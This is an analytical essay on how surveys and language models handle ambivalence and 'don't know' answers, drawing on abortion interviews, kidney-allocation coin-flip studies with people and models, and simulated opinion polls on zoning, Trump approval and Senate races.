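Bruce's team let people explain their views in interviews that averaged 75 minutes, held in six states between March and August 2019. The researchers sent 2,500 randomly chosen people letters that mentioned only a "social issue", and recruited others to make the group resemble the American population. When asked whether they were morally opposed to abortion, 38 percent of participants said "it depends", a third said yes and 29 percent said no. The group was too small and too carefully selected to give national percentages, but "it depends"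 was also the most common answer in the 2018 General Social Survey, which included the same question, at 44 percent.

The interviewees gave many conditions, including the woman's health, rape, how far along the pregnancy was, whether the couple had used contraception and whether the parents could support a child. Dave, who has a pilot's licence, compared judging an abortion to investigating a plane crash, where one has to examine every step that led to the outcome. But the explanation people gave most often was that they had no business judging someone else's decision. Virginia said she could judge the morality of an abortion only if it were her own.

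Bruce calls everyone who said "it depends" ambivalent, but many of them have conditional preferences. James opposes abortion except to save the mother's life. He may know what he thinks in every case, and a researcher who specified the case would get a definite answer. Elise, by contrast, told the interviewer, "I feel one way, and then I feel another way." More details about the pregnancy might not help her decide. Virginia fits neither description, because she declines to act as a judge.

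People who gave the same answer to the general question about legality also disagreed about what the law should be. Half the interviewees wanted abortion to be legal only under certain circumstances, and the team asked these 109 people about particular cases. Of these, 100 would allow it if the pregnancy seriously endangered the woman's health, 89 after rape, about two thirds if the baby was likely to have a serious defect, and only four in ten for a married woman who wanted no more children.

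Firm answers also hid conditions. Anthony thought the law should treat each case separately, but chose "illegal in all circumstances" because he couldn't say who would decide the cases. Helen said she wasn't morally opposed to abortion, but that nobody should have one after twelve weeks. Jim said he would tell a telephone pollster "no", but would put his wife's life first if he had to choose. Bruce concludes that surveys underestimate how conflicted people are. This is plausible, although a long conversation may also create new doubts. Either way, a machine trained on these people's survey answers would learn much simpler views than the ones they described.

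### Answers as samples

Lydia first called herself "pro-choice", then said she was both pro-choice and pro-life, and later said she was neither. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered an explanation for answers like hers. They argued that most people have a collection of considerations on each issue rather than a finished opinion. These considerations are reasons or feelings for or against something, and they often conflict. When an interviewer asks a question, a few come to mind, and the person answers by averaging them. Different ones may come to mind next month, so the answer may change.

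In a simple model of this effect, a person has two possible answers and a large stock of considerations, and one consideration that comes to mind at random decides the answer in each interview. If half of Nora's considerations favour legal abortion and half oppose it, her answers in two interviews will match half the time. Someone with nine favourable considerations out of ten will give matching answers 82 percent of the time. In this model, thinking longer makes answers more consistent only for people who lean one way. If three considerations come to mind and the majority decides the answer, the second person's answers will match about 95 percent of the time, but Nora's will still match only half the time.

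This account predicts that people will switch back and forth between answers without their views drifting in any direction, as they did in Converse's panel. It also predicts that earlier questions can change later answers by bringing some considerations to mind. Finally, it predicts that people with conflicting considerations will give the least stable answers. Zaller and Feldman had data on this from a 1987 survey in which interviewers asked people what had come to mind as they considered questions about issues such as government services. People who mentioned considerations on both sides were more likely to change their answers when interviewed again.

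Other research is mixed on whether ambivalent people change their answers more. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* found that among registered Florida voters asked about abortion, the link between ambivalence and opinion stability depended on how certain they were of their attitudes. Earlier studies found the same in college students. Counting people's considerations for and against is therefore not enough to predict who will change their answers.

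Converse blamed unstable answers on missing opinions and Achen blamed them on vague questions, but Zaller and Feldman's account suggests that people may also answer a clear question inconsistently because they have conflicting reasons. The pattern of answers can't distinguish these people from people with no opinion. If 600 evenly torn people replaced the 600 guessers in the earlier imaginary panel, every number in the table would stay the same. Repeating the question shows that someone wavers, but separate positive and negative ratings are needed to show whether the person has strong feelings or none.

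### Testing a machine for mixed feelings

Researchers usually question language models in ways that can't detect ambivalence. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods. Most studies take their questions from opinion polls, surveys of values or political orientation tests, and the review doesn't list separate positive and negative scales among the formats used. A later study may have used such scales with simulated respondents. This would take little work, since the questions already exist and human answers are easy to collect.

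Each simulated respondent would have to give both ratings, because group averages can be misleading. If half of a group rates abortion 4 and 1 and the other half rates it 1 and 4, both ratings average 2.5. Putting those averages into the Griffin formula gives 2.5, which suggests moderate ambivalence, though every person in the group has the lowest possible score of -0.5. A model could therefore match both human averages by simulating ambivalent people, even though the real group is split between two firm, opposing views.

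A language model may also overstate ambivalence. It can produce arguments for and against almost anything, and might give high ratings on both scales when simulating people who are firmly on one side. The test should therefore include people with settled views, along with topics most people feel little about, such as Priester and Petty's wall paint. A simulated respondent with strong mixed feelings about beige paint probably doesn't reflect any real person's attitude.

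The questions should cover elective and traumatic abortions separately, since a person's ambivalence about one is a poor predictor of their attitude to the other. They should include "it depends" as an answer, with a follow-up about what it depends on. For James, a good model would identify danger to the mother's life as the deciding factor and give a definite answer once told whether her life was in danger. For Elise, it would remain undecided even when given the facts.

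The test should also include a question about whether the person feels torn, preferably in a separate session, because answering about both sides can change the feeling. For a language model, that means a new conversation, without the earlier ratings in its context. Felt ambivalence shouldn't correlate too strongly with the ambivalence calculated from the ratings. In the student samples, the two correlated at 0.35 to 0.39 for abortion, so a simulated sample with a correlation of 0.9 would be far more coherent than the people it was meant to represent.

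## Who gets the kidney: undecided people and decided models

A person can stay torn about abortion for years, but a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients who need it must choose between them. Researchers have put imaginary versions of this choice to people and, more recently, to language models. Participants read a few facts about each patient, such as age, drinking habits and number of children, and say who should get the kidney. In some of the studies, they also learn that the patient who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The later studies reused patients from the earlier ones, so we can compare how often people and models hesitate, and over which patients.

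### People who would rather flip a coin

McElfresh and colleagues showed 15 pairs of patients to 122 Americans recruited online. Sixty of them had to choose a patient. The other 62 could also choose to "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30 percent).

Some people who choose to flip a coin between two patients seem to lean towards one of them. When the coin was available, 62 percent of answers favoured the more popular patient in the pair, 8 percent favoured the less popular one, and the rest chose the coin. Without the coin, 83 percent favoured the more popular patient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the would-be flippers chose the more popular patient, rather than the half we would expect if choosing the coin only meant calling the patients equal.

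The lean was much stronger in one of the pairs. Of the 60 people who had to choose, 54 picked the same patient, yet 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so. By the same arithmetic, nearly all of those 35 would have picked the popular patient if forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe this pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people flip the coin when they may, but those who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker.

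This amounts to a small-improvement test, with one drink fewer as the improvement. The result is inconclusive, but these people aren't quite like Joel with his desserts, since nearly all of them lean the same way when forced to choose. They probably notice the difference in drinking but think it too small, or the wrong kind of reason, to decide who lives. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people flip a coin because it seems fair and others because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. Either way, a system that learned only from forced choices would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time, although most of the people it learned from would rather have given both patients a chance.

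### Formulas for a coin flip

McElfresh and colleagues turned several possible reasons for flipping into formulas. As in Bradley-Terry, each patient has a score, u, which here is a weighted sum of age, drinking and dependents. Each of the three possible answers then gets its own score, S, and the chance of an answer is

P(answer) = exp(S_answer) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B) + exp(S_flip))

The reasons differ in how they set the three scores. For someone who flips when the patients are too similar,

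S_A = u_A - u_B,  S_B = u_B - u_A,  S_flip = λ

where λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. For someone who flips when both patients are deserving,

S_A = u_A,  S_B = u_B,  S_flip = 2 × min(u_A, u_B) - λ

so that the coin becomes attractive when even the weaker candidate scores well. Someone who flips when neither patient is deserving has the same S_A and S_B, but S_flip is just λ, which wins when both patients score badly. The table shows how often each of these three people would flip if λ were 1.

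| Scores of the two patients | Flips if too similar | Flips if both deserving | Flips if neither deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 58% | 58% | 16% |
| 0 and 0 | 58% | 16% | 58% |
| 4 and 1 | 12% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who flips a coin because the patients are too similar treats two strong candidates the same as two weak ones, because only the difference between their scores counts. The other two formulas also use the level of the scores. The formula for two deserving patients is close to what Flanigan and Si call conflict, where the reasons on both sides are strong and neither side is far ahead.

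McElfresh and colleagues used a separate formula for conflict, in which the score for choosing a patient is that patient's smallest advantage on any feature. A younger patient who drinks more gets a negative score because of the drinking. A person who decides this way tends to flip a coin unless one patient is better in every respect. For completeness, they also modeled someone who flips a coin when the patients are very different, although they found this counterintuitive.

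To see which formula fitted best, they gave another 132 people 40 randomly generated pairs each, again with the option to flip a coin. They excluded the 26 people who never flipped. For each of the other 106, they fitted every formula to half of the answers and checked it against the other half. The too-similar formula was best for 29 people, the both-deserving one for 22, the very-different one for 11 and the neither-deserving one for 8. The conflict formula was never the best. A small neural network, whose predictions come without an explanation, was best for 30 people, and either a standard choice model or random guessing was best for the remaining 6.

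McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people flip for different reasons, which is plausible, but the formulas were nearly tied. For a typical person, the both-deserving formula gave the answers in the second half a geometric average probability of about 44 percent, compared with 43 percent for the too-similar formula, 41 percent for the neither-deserving formula and 33 percent for guessing at random among three answers. With margins this small and only 20 answers to learn from, different formulas would come first for different people even if everyone flipped for the same reason. The poor result for conflict may also be due more to that particular formula, which requires one patient to be better on every count, than to conflict itself. There is firmer evidence that models with an explicit reason for flipping predicted people better than the standard choice model did. The formulas based on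 differences also beat the standard model among 132 other people who had no coin and always had to choose.

### Asking again on another day

A coin-flip option detects indecision that people are willing to report. Repeating the question is another way to look for it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, with no coin-flip option. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

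In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On three easy pairs of patients, they departed from their usual choice in less than 1 percent of answers. On three pairs chosen to divide opinion, they did so in 12 to 14 percent. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

In one of the difficult pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, looked after an elderly relative and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. People chose the first patient in 53 percent of all answers. The repeated answers show that this near-even split came mostly from people who consistently favored different patients, rather than from individuals changing their answers. Two answers from different people would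 disagree about half the time, while two answers from the same person would disagree roughly 19 percent of the time, judging by the average stability and its spread. The remaining 31 points reflect lasting differences between people.

The reversals don't look like carelessness. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. On the pair just described, answers that went against a person's usual choice took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the others. Reversals were also more common when the person's other answers implied that the two patients had similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who reverses may be indifferent, and could then pick either patient while following a stable rule, though they add that the result still matters to the patients.

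That reading can't be checked because participants had no option to flip a coin, but a larger study found similar instability. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people completed at least three sessions and changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to simplify their rule between sessions by using fewer features, while others varied without any pattern. A list of choices doesn't show why someone's answers changed, but a developer should treat different reasons differently, because someone who has reconsidered may want a model to follow the newer answer, while someone who was tired may not care which answer it follows.

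### Hesitation that the answers hide

Interviews can reveal some of what the choices leave out. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to talk through three kidney choices, two of them based on Boerstler's difficult pairs. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it. One first said that the number of hours a patient could work shouldn't count, but then began to use it as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

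Twelve people gave the kidney to a patient with a dependent who would gain 10 years of life, and 8 gave it to a patient without one who would gain 20. One of the 8 described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and falling back on the years of life gained. Among the 12, one thought the positives and negatives cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. Another was thinking of the patient's child and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Several participants who struggled with such choices wanted to know more about the patients and said that this might change their answer, so their preferences were at least partly conditional. In a dataset of forced choices, all of these people would look as decided as someone who had no doubt.

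The interviews also cast doubt on the scores in McElfresh's formulas, which add the same amount for every additional dependent. Half the interviewees used cut-offs or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One saw no point in distinguishing between one child and two, since losing a parent is terrible either way. If two patients differ only in whether they have one child or two, this person should find them equal, but a weighted sum puts one of them ahead. A model can therefore predict most of someone's choices well and still be wrong about which pairs leave them undecided.

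### Nine language models make the choice

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 of McElfresh's original pairs to nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Google's Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1), Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model worked through all 14 pairs in the order people had seen them, with its earlier answers still in its context, and repeated the series 60 times.

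When people had to choose a patient, they went against the majority in 17.31 percent of answers. The models' figures ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama (2 of 840 answers) to 6.19 percent for Claude. For a model, the majority is its own most common answer to each pair, so a low figure shows consistency and doesn't imply agreement with people. For example, Claude usually preferred the patient with fewer dependents, while most people preferred the one with more.

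Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin. The models still almost always chose a patient. Claude flipped most often, but much less often than people did. Four of the models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama and the two older Gemini models) never flipped, even when the researchers lowered or raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish, so this is little evidence of moral hesitation.

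The models may have avoided the coin because it sounds flippant. To check this, Dickerson and colleagues replaced it with four other options, three of them drawn from McElfresh's reasons: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no version made indecision common. McElfresh's participants saw only the coin, so nobody knows how many would have picked a harsh option like "Neither patient deserves the kidney".

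Some models did choose to flip a coin in one variation, where each pair came up in a fresh conversation without the earlier answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped on two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama always did so on one such pair. These few flips were reasonable, since people also tend to flip when the patients differ by a single drink. They also suggest that the models were decisive partly because they had already answered other questions decisively.

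Another part may come from how the models weigh features. In a separate test with patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama always chose the lighter drinker. Other models applied the same kind of lexicographic rule to bundles of gifts. Such a rule leaves little reason to hesitate unless the patients tie on the top feature. Most people in the original study ranked age above drinking, but would still give the kidney to an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

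The models also gave firm answers on the pairs that had divided Boerstler's participants. They agreed with people on the easy pairs, but on several of the difficult ones most models favoured the patient fewer people had chosen. They gave more weight to years of life gained and the hours a patient could work, and less to time on the waiting list. Someone who consulted one of these models about a difficult pair would therefore get a firm answer that most people might not agree with.

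### One model and many people

The human figure of 17.31 percent may not be directly comparable with the models' 0.24 to 6.19 percent. The human figure comes from about 60 people who each answered once, while each model's figure comes from one model that answered 60 times. The human figure therefore mixes disagreement between people with wavering by individuals.

Boerstler's data allow a fairer comparison with the models. Across all six repeated pairs, easy and difficult, individual people departed from their own usual choice in about 4 percent of answers in one study and 7 percent in the other. The models' figures overlap with that range, but most are lower. However, the models saw different pairs, and in nine of their 14 the two patients differed in only one feature, which probably made the choice easier. On this evidence, a language model that gives the same answer nearly every time is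 not very different from a single consistent person.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating a model as a population. If hospitals or patients all consult the same system, its answers will replace many people's judgments, so it matters whether the answers are as varied as those judgments. This is a good reason to worry about a single model that advises everybody, but it doesn't show that the model is less hesitant than a person.

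The coin-flip result is better evidence of that, because each flip is one person's report of not wanting to choose. But 26 of the 132 people in McElfresh's second survey never flipped in 40 pairs, so a model that never flips resembles about one person in five. Yet many of the nine models resembled that fifth, and none came near the average.

Telling a model whom to represent might help if the only trouble were that it has to stand in for many people at once. Dickerson and colleagues tried this by showing models 20 past decisions by one person, including coin flips, and asking them to predict that person's next 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 47 to 54 percent correct, but GPT-4o fell from 48 to 44 percent and DeepSeek-V3 from 48 to 43 percent. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions got 76 percent right, so the decisions contained plenty of information about the person that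 the language models mostly failed to use.

### Training a model to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They took the answers of the 132 people in McElfresh's second survey who could flip a coin, and used 30 from each person for training (3,960 in all) and the remaining 10 for testing. They ran a parallel experiment with the answers of people who had no coin. The table gives the percentage of human answers that each model predicted correctly, rounded to whole numbers.

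| Model | With coin, before | With coin, after | No coin, before | No coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 45 | 66 | 58 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 57 | 54 | 69 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 56 | 56 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 59 | 57 | 74 |

Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, improved from 45.23 to 65.83 percent when the coin was available, about level with a small neural network (66.56 percent) and a decision tree (64.40 percent) trained only on these answers. None of the models flipped the coin before the training, but they did so fairly often afterwards.

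But the models often flipped in the wrong places. More than 60 percent of their flips fell on answers where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the flips that people made. These rates look poor, but judging them requires knowing how often random flips would coincide with human ones.

If people flipped in 30 percent of the 1,320 test answers, the rate in McElfresh's first survey, they flipped 396 times. A model that matched exactly a quarter of those flips would get 99 right. If those 99 were exactly 40 percent of the model's own flips, it flipped about 248 times. This is the best case the reported figures allow, and the table compares it with a model that flips equally often but at random.

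| | Flips at random | Best case for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Model and person both flip | 74 | 99 |
| Model flips, person chooses a patient | 174 (70% of the model's flips) | 149 (60%) |
| Person flips, model chooses a patient | 322 (81% of the person's flips) | 297 (75%) |

At best, then, the trained models matched about a third more human flips than chance would. That figure depends on how often people flipped in the test. If people flipped in 40 percent of answers, the models did no better than chance, and if they flipped in 20 percent, the models may have done up to twice as well as chance. Under any of these assumptions, the models learned to flip much better than they learned when to flip.

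The same calculation helps explain the rise in accuracy. If 30 percent of human answers were flips and a model matched at most a quarter of them, correct flips added at most 7.5 points to its score. Qwen gained 20.6 points, so at least 13 of them must have come from better predictions of which patient people would choose. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could easily think the model had learned much more about indecision than it had.

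Not all of the misplaced flips are due to flaws in the models. Each training example described the two patients but not the person answering, so the models could learn which pairs people in general tend to flip on, but not whether a particular answer came from a frequent flipper or from one of the 26 people who never flipped. Information about the person seems to help. The small neural network got 76 percent right when trained on one individual's answers and 67 percent when trained on everyone's together, though the comparison is rough because the two tests divided the answers differently. People may also be inconsistent about when they flip. Nobody in these studies answered the same pair twice with a coin available, so the best achievable score is unknown. If coin flips are as inconsistent as "don't know" answers in opinion surveys, even a perfect model of a person would miss many of them.

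A different kind of training might still do better. Dickerson and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for matching the whole distribution of human answers to a pair of patients, so that it learns, for instance, that 35 of 62 people would flip a coin. A model can also learn about the patients from a recorded coin flip, since under the too-similar formula a flip means their scores are probably close.

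### Newer models and the lottery

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced nearly all of them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, found almost the opposite behaviour. It tested 12 language models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on stories about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has damaged their own health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly, and the other hasn't. The options are to give the kidney to one of the two patients or to choose between them at random.

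Most people gave the kidney to the patient who wasn't to blame. The models mostly chose to allocate it at random, and those that reasoned at length were, if anything, more inclined to do so. People and models agreed on how responsible the other patient was for the harmful behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the models also agreed that it would be unfair to let that behaviour decide who gets the kidney.

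Language models may not have become more hesitant. The stories draw attention to blame, while the earlier pairs listed only a few numbers, so the change may be due to the question as much as to the models. A random allocation also isn't necessarily a sign of indecision, since someone who thinks every patient deserves an equal chance may choose a lottery without hesitation. The models' answers fit that description, because Hosseini and colleagues found that individual models tended to repeat the same response.

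Some of McElfresh's participants may also have flipped the coin because they firmly believed it was fair. A survey could separate these people from the undecided by replacing the coin flip with two answers, one for wanting a lottery because it is fair and one for being unable to decide.

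## A poll on zoning: simulated respondents who always have an opinion

Nobody has to reach a decision in an opinion poll, unlike in a hospital, and on unfamiliar subjects many people don't. Polling real people is getting more expensive, so some companies now offer polls answered by a language model. A simulated public should include roughly as many undecided people as the real one, but on a question about zoning the simulation was far off.

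### 1,500 people and their personas

Verasight, an American polling company, surveyed 1,500 adults in June 2025 and then tried to reproduce their answers with language models. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes the test. The researchers wrote a persona for each respondent, a few sentences that gave their age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. They sent a model one persona at a time with a question and its answer options, and the model had to return one of the options word for word. Of the several OpenAI models they tried, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, came closest to the human answers, closer than GPT-5.

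One question was about zoning, the local rules that can stop developers from building apartments and townhouses. According to the question, limiting these rules would allow more homes but take some control away from the local community.

| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep local zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
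| Don't know/not sure | 29% | 0% |

About 435 of the 1,500 people didn't know, but the model gave every one of their personas an opinion. The simulated poll also put the other side in the lead. A campaigner who saw only that poll would think most Americans wanted to limit zoning rules, when about as many people had no opinion as wanted to limit them.

The two errors may be connected. If all the undecided people had joined the side of reform and everyone else had kept their position, the result would have been 57 to 43, very close to the simulated one. If the undecided had split like everyone else, it would have been 39 to 61. The totals don't show which individual answers changed, though, and the model probably got many people wrong in both directions. On the question of Donald Trump's performance as president, it put roughly 20 percent of people on the wrong side.

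Asked whether they approved of Trump, 3 percent of real people said they didn't know, compared with almost none of the simulated respondents. Morris points out that 3 percent of American adults is about 8 million people. Otherwise the simulation was fairly accurate. In it, 39 percent approved of Trump and 60 percent disapproved, compared with 42 and 55 percent of real people.

Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. But it published its prompts and survey questions, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

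### Asking for the most likely answer

The prompt asked for the response "that you think is most likely given the question and persona". This instruction can remove "don't know" from a poll even if the model estimates everyone's opinions perfectly. Suppose each persona has a 28 percent chance of wanting to limit the rules, 43 percent of wanting to keep them and 29 percent of not knowing. The most likely answer for all 1,500 personas is then "keep", so the poll shows 100 percent support for keeping the rules.

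With three options, an answer needs at least a one-in-three chance to be the most likely, so a persona with a 29 percent chance of not knowing will never say "don't know". The question about Trump had five options, which lowered the minimum to one in five. Since only 3 percent of people didn't know, few personas would have reached that minimum. Even a perfect model that followed the instruction would have left out nearly all the "don't know" answers about Trump, so their absence is weak evidence against the model.

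The instruction is a less convincing explanation for why the lead changed on zoning. If the personas are similar, choosing the most likely answer makes the leading side look stronger. It can reverse the lead only if the personas differ in a particular way, as in this invented example.

| Share of personas | Limit | Keep | Don't know | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 37% | 34% | 29% | Limit |
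| 41% | 15% | 56% | 29% | Keep |
| Average | 28% | 43% | 29% | |

These probabilities average out to the real result, but if each person gives their most likely answer, 59 percent favour limiting the rules, 41 percent favour keeping them and nobody answers "don't know", as in the simulation. The instruction alone could therefore in principle produce the simulated result, but only if most people leaned very slightly towards reform, the rest opposed it strongly, and age, income, party and the other traits predicted which group each person was in. It is more likely that the model was wrong about what people thought.

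### Wrong about what people think

A later Verasight survey contains clear examples of such mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared 2,000 adults' answers with GPT-5.2's. On 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share for each option was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. Verasight also published tables of the results under the same title.

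One question asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market. Forty-three percent of people chose "somewhat important", the most common answer, and 23 percent chose the middle option, "not important or unimportant". All the simulated respondents chose "somewhat important". A model could estimate people's opinions correctly and still produce this result by giving every simulated respondent the most common answer.

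That can't be what happened on a question about health care. Asked how often it had been easy to get the care they needed in the last six months, 43 percent of people answered "always", including 67 percent of those aged 65 or over. No simulated respondent did. When 67 percent of a group gives an answer, it must be the most likely answer for at least some of them. A model with accurate estimates would have chosen "always" for some older people, so GPT-5.2's estimates were wrong.

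GPT-4o-mini's estimates about zoning were probably wrong too. The question presented the change as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a set of proposals that people began debating after the model's training data ended. With little other information, the model may have relied on the question's wording, which promised more homes. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 language models with a large American election survey and found that the models' answers were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

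More information about each person doesn't reliably correct the estimates. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, gave GPT-5 people's voting records and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, and told it to reason step by step. This made its estimates of Trump's approval less accurate. They suspect the model sometimes put undecided people on the wrong side. But the simulation was also off by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status. That question began "If you had to choose" and had no "don't know" option, so missing "don't know" answers can't explain that error.

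The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that also relies on surveys of real people, reached a similar conclusion about digital twins. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Aaron Smith and five colleagues (2026) found that simulated surveys gave poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and to give nearly the same answer to some questions.

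Verasight's health care question shows both patterns. Among real respondents, 33 percent of those with incomes under $50,000 and 34 percent of those with incomes over $150,000 answered "usually." Among the simulated respondents, the shares were 0 and 96 percent. Choosing a single best answer for each persona can have this effect, because a small difference between rich and poor can change the best answer for nearly everyone in a group.

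### Training on opinions

The instruction to choose the most likely answer is enough to explain why no simulated respondent said "don't know" about zoning. But the model may also underestimate how often people have no opinion, for two plausible reasons related to how developers train language models.

One is the text that models learn from. Articles, comments and letters about zoning come from people who care about it, so the text would contain many arguments for and against apartment buildings and very little from the 29 percent who didn't know. News stories about polls may add to the imbalance by concentrating on the two sides.

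The other is the later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer. A rater who asks for a restaurant recommendation will probably prefer a name to "I'm not sure". If a model learns from many such judgments to commit to an answer, it may do the same when it plays someone with no opinion.

Early research offers some support for the second explanation. In 2023, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether language models reacted as people do to changes in a survey question, such as adding a middle option or a "don't know". The models mostly didn't, and those trained on human feedback were generally less like people. But those models are now several generations old, and a model can react unlike people without avoiding "don't know".

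A better test would be to ask the same model the zoning question before and after the later stage of training. If "don't know" became rarer, the training would be the cause. This is hard to do with commercial models because developers often don't release the earlier versions, and those versions follow instructions less reliably (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*).

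The personas and the prompt may also have contributed. The personas didn't mention how closely people followed politics, although people who know little about politics are much more likely to have no opinion. The prompt also told the model that it "must answer the question", which could easily make it less likely to choose "don't know", even though that answer was permitted.

### Asking for probabilities

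In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe Verasight's later pipeline as an attempt to build the strongest simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. They gave these profiles to GPT-5.4 and asked it to estimate the probability of every answer to 16 questions, instead of giving a single answer as in the earlier pipeline.

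Counting the probability of every answer, instead of only each profile's most likely answer, keeps "don't know" in the poll's results. If the model gave each of a thousand profiles a 29 percent chance of "don't know", the poll would have 29 percent "don't know" answers.

The pipeline's average error was 6.6 points. On Trump's approval and voting for Congress, it did almost as well as a new poll of 1,000 people would, but it did much worse on less familiar subjects.

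The prompt for GPT-5.4 in the report's appendix also specified how common "don't know" answers should be. It included the instruction "Do NOT default to having an opinion" and gave a range for each type of question. The table shows the ranges for six of the 16 questions.

| Question | Average error, in points | "Don't know" range in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 | 2-5% |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 | 2-5% |
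| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 | 18-35% |
| Voting for a new party | 10.1 | 18-35% |
| Federal budget | 11.0 | 18-35% |
| Awareness of US airstrikes in Venezuela | 12.8 | 2-5% |

The human results that the first simulation missed, 3 percent on Trump and 29 percent on zoning, fall within the prompt's ranges for those types of question. A model that followed the prompt would have come much closer to them, but only because the researchers had supplied the approximate answer. Supplying ranges is a sensible way to improve a forecast, since pollsters know from experience which subjects leave people undecided, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can work out how many people have no opinion. The ranges can also be wrong. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 38.5 percent of people offered a "don't know" option chose it on the estate tax, which is above the highest range.

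The prompt also lists deportation among the subjects that many Americans have never considered, which is surprising because the survey question mentioned that Trump had campaigned on it. The simulation was off by 9.2 points on that question. If GPT-5.4 made too many simulated respondents undecided, the prompt may have caused part of the error.

The published errors don't show how well the pipeline did on "don't know" answers, because each is an average over all the options for a question. For the question about Venezuela, an average error of 12.8 points over five options means that about 32 percent of the answers were in the wrong category. "Don't know" probably accounts for little of this, since people usually know whether they have heard about something. The airstrikes happened after GPT-5.4's training, so the model had no information about how much attention they received.

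The model also has to give "don't know" answers to the right respondents. According to the prompt, people who are young, have less education or don't follow the news closely are more likely to say "don't know" about policies. This helps somewhat, but the model might still assign nearly the same probability to everyone. Similarly, when the researchers added current news and an estimate of national opinion to the prompt, the simulated respondents moved towards the national figures and differed less from one another. If every profile had a 25 percent chance of "don't know", the poll could have the right number of undecided people without showing which people were undecided.

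Morris and colleagues suggest that predicting nonattitudes in a separate step might help. The model would first estimate whether a person had an opinion and only then what it was, like a human survey with a strong filter. Researchers could compare the first estimate with real "don't know" answers, as long as the prompt didn't already contain the expected rates.

### Undecided voters in the midterms

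Elections are an easier test for simulated polls because parties and past votes predict much of the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 Senate races in November 2026. The researchers created 1,000 personas for each state and had GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, estimate each persona's vote probabilities. They fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model couldn't have learned the results during training.

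The simulation's typical error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners, and the polling averages picked 10. With so few races, the difference between the two methods could partly be luck.

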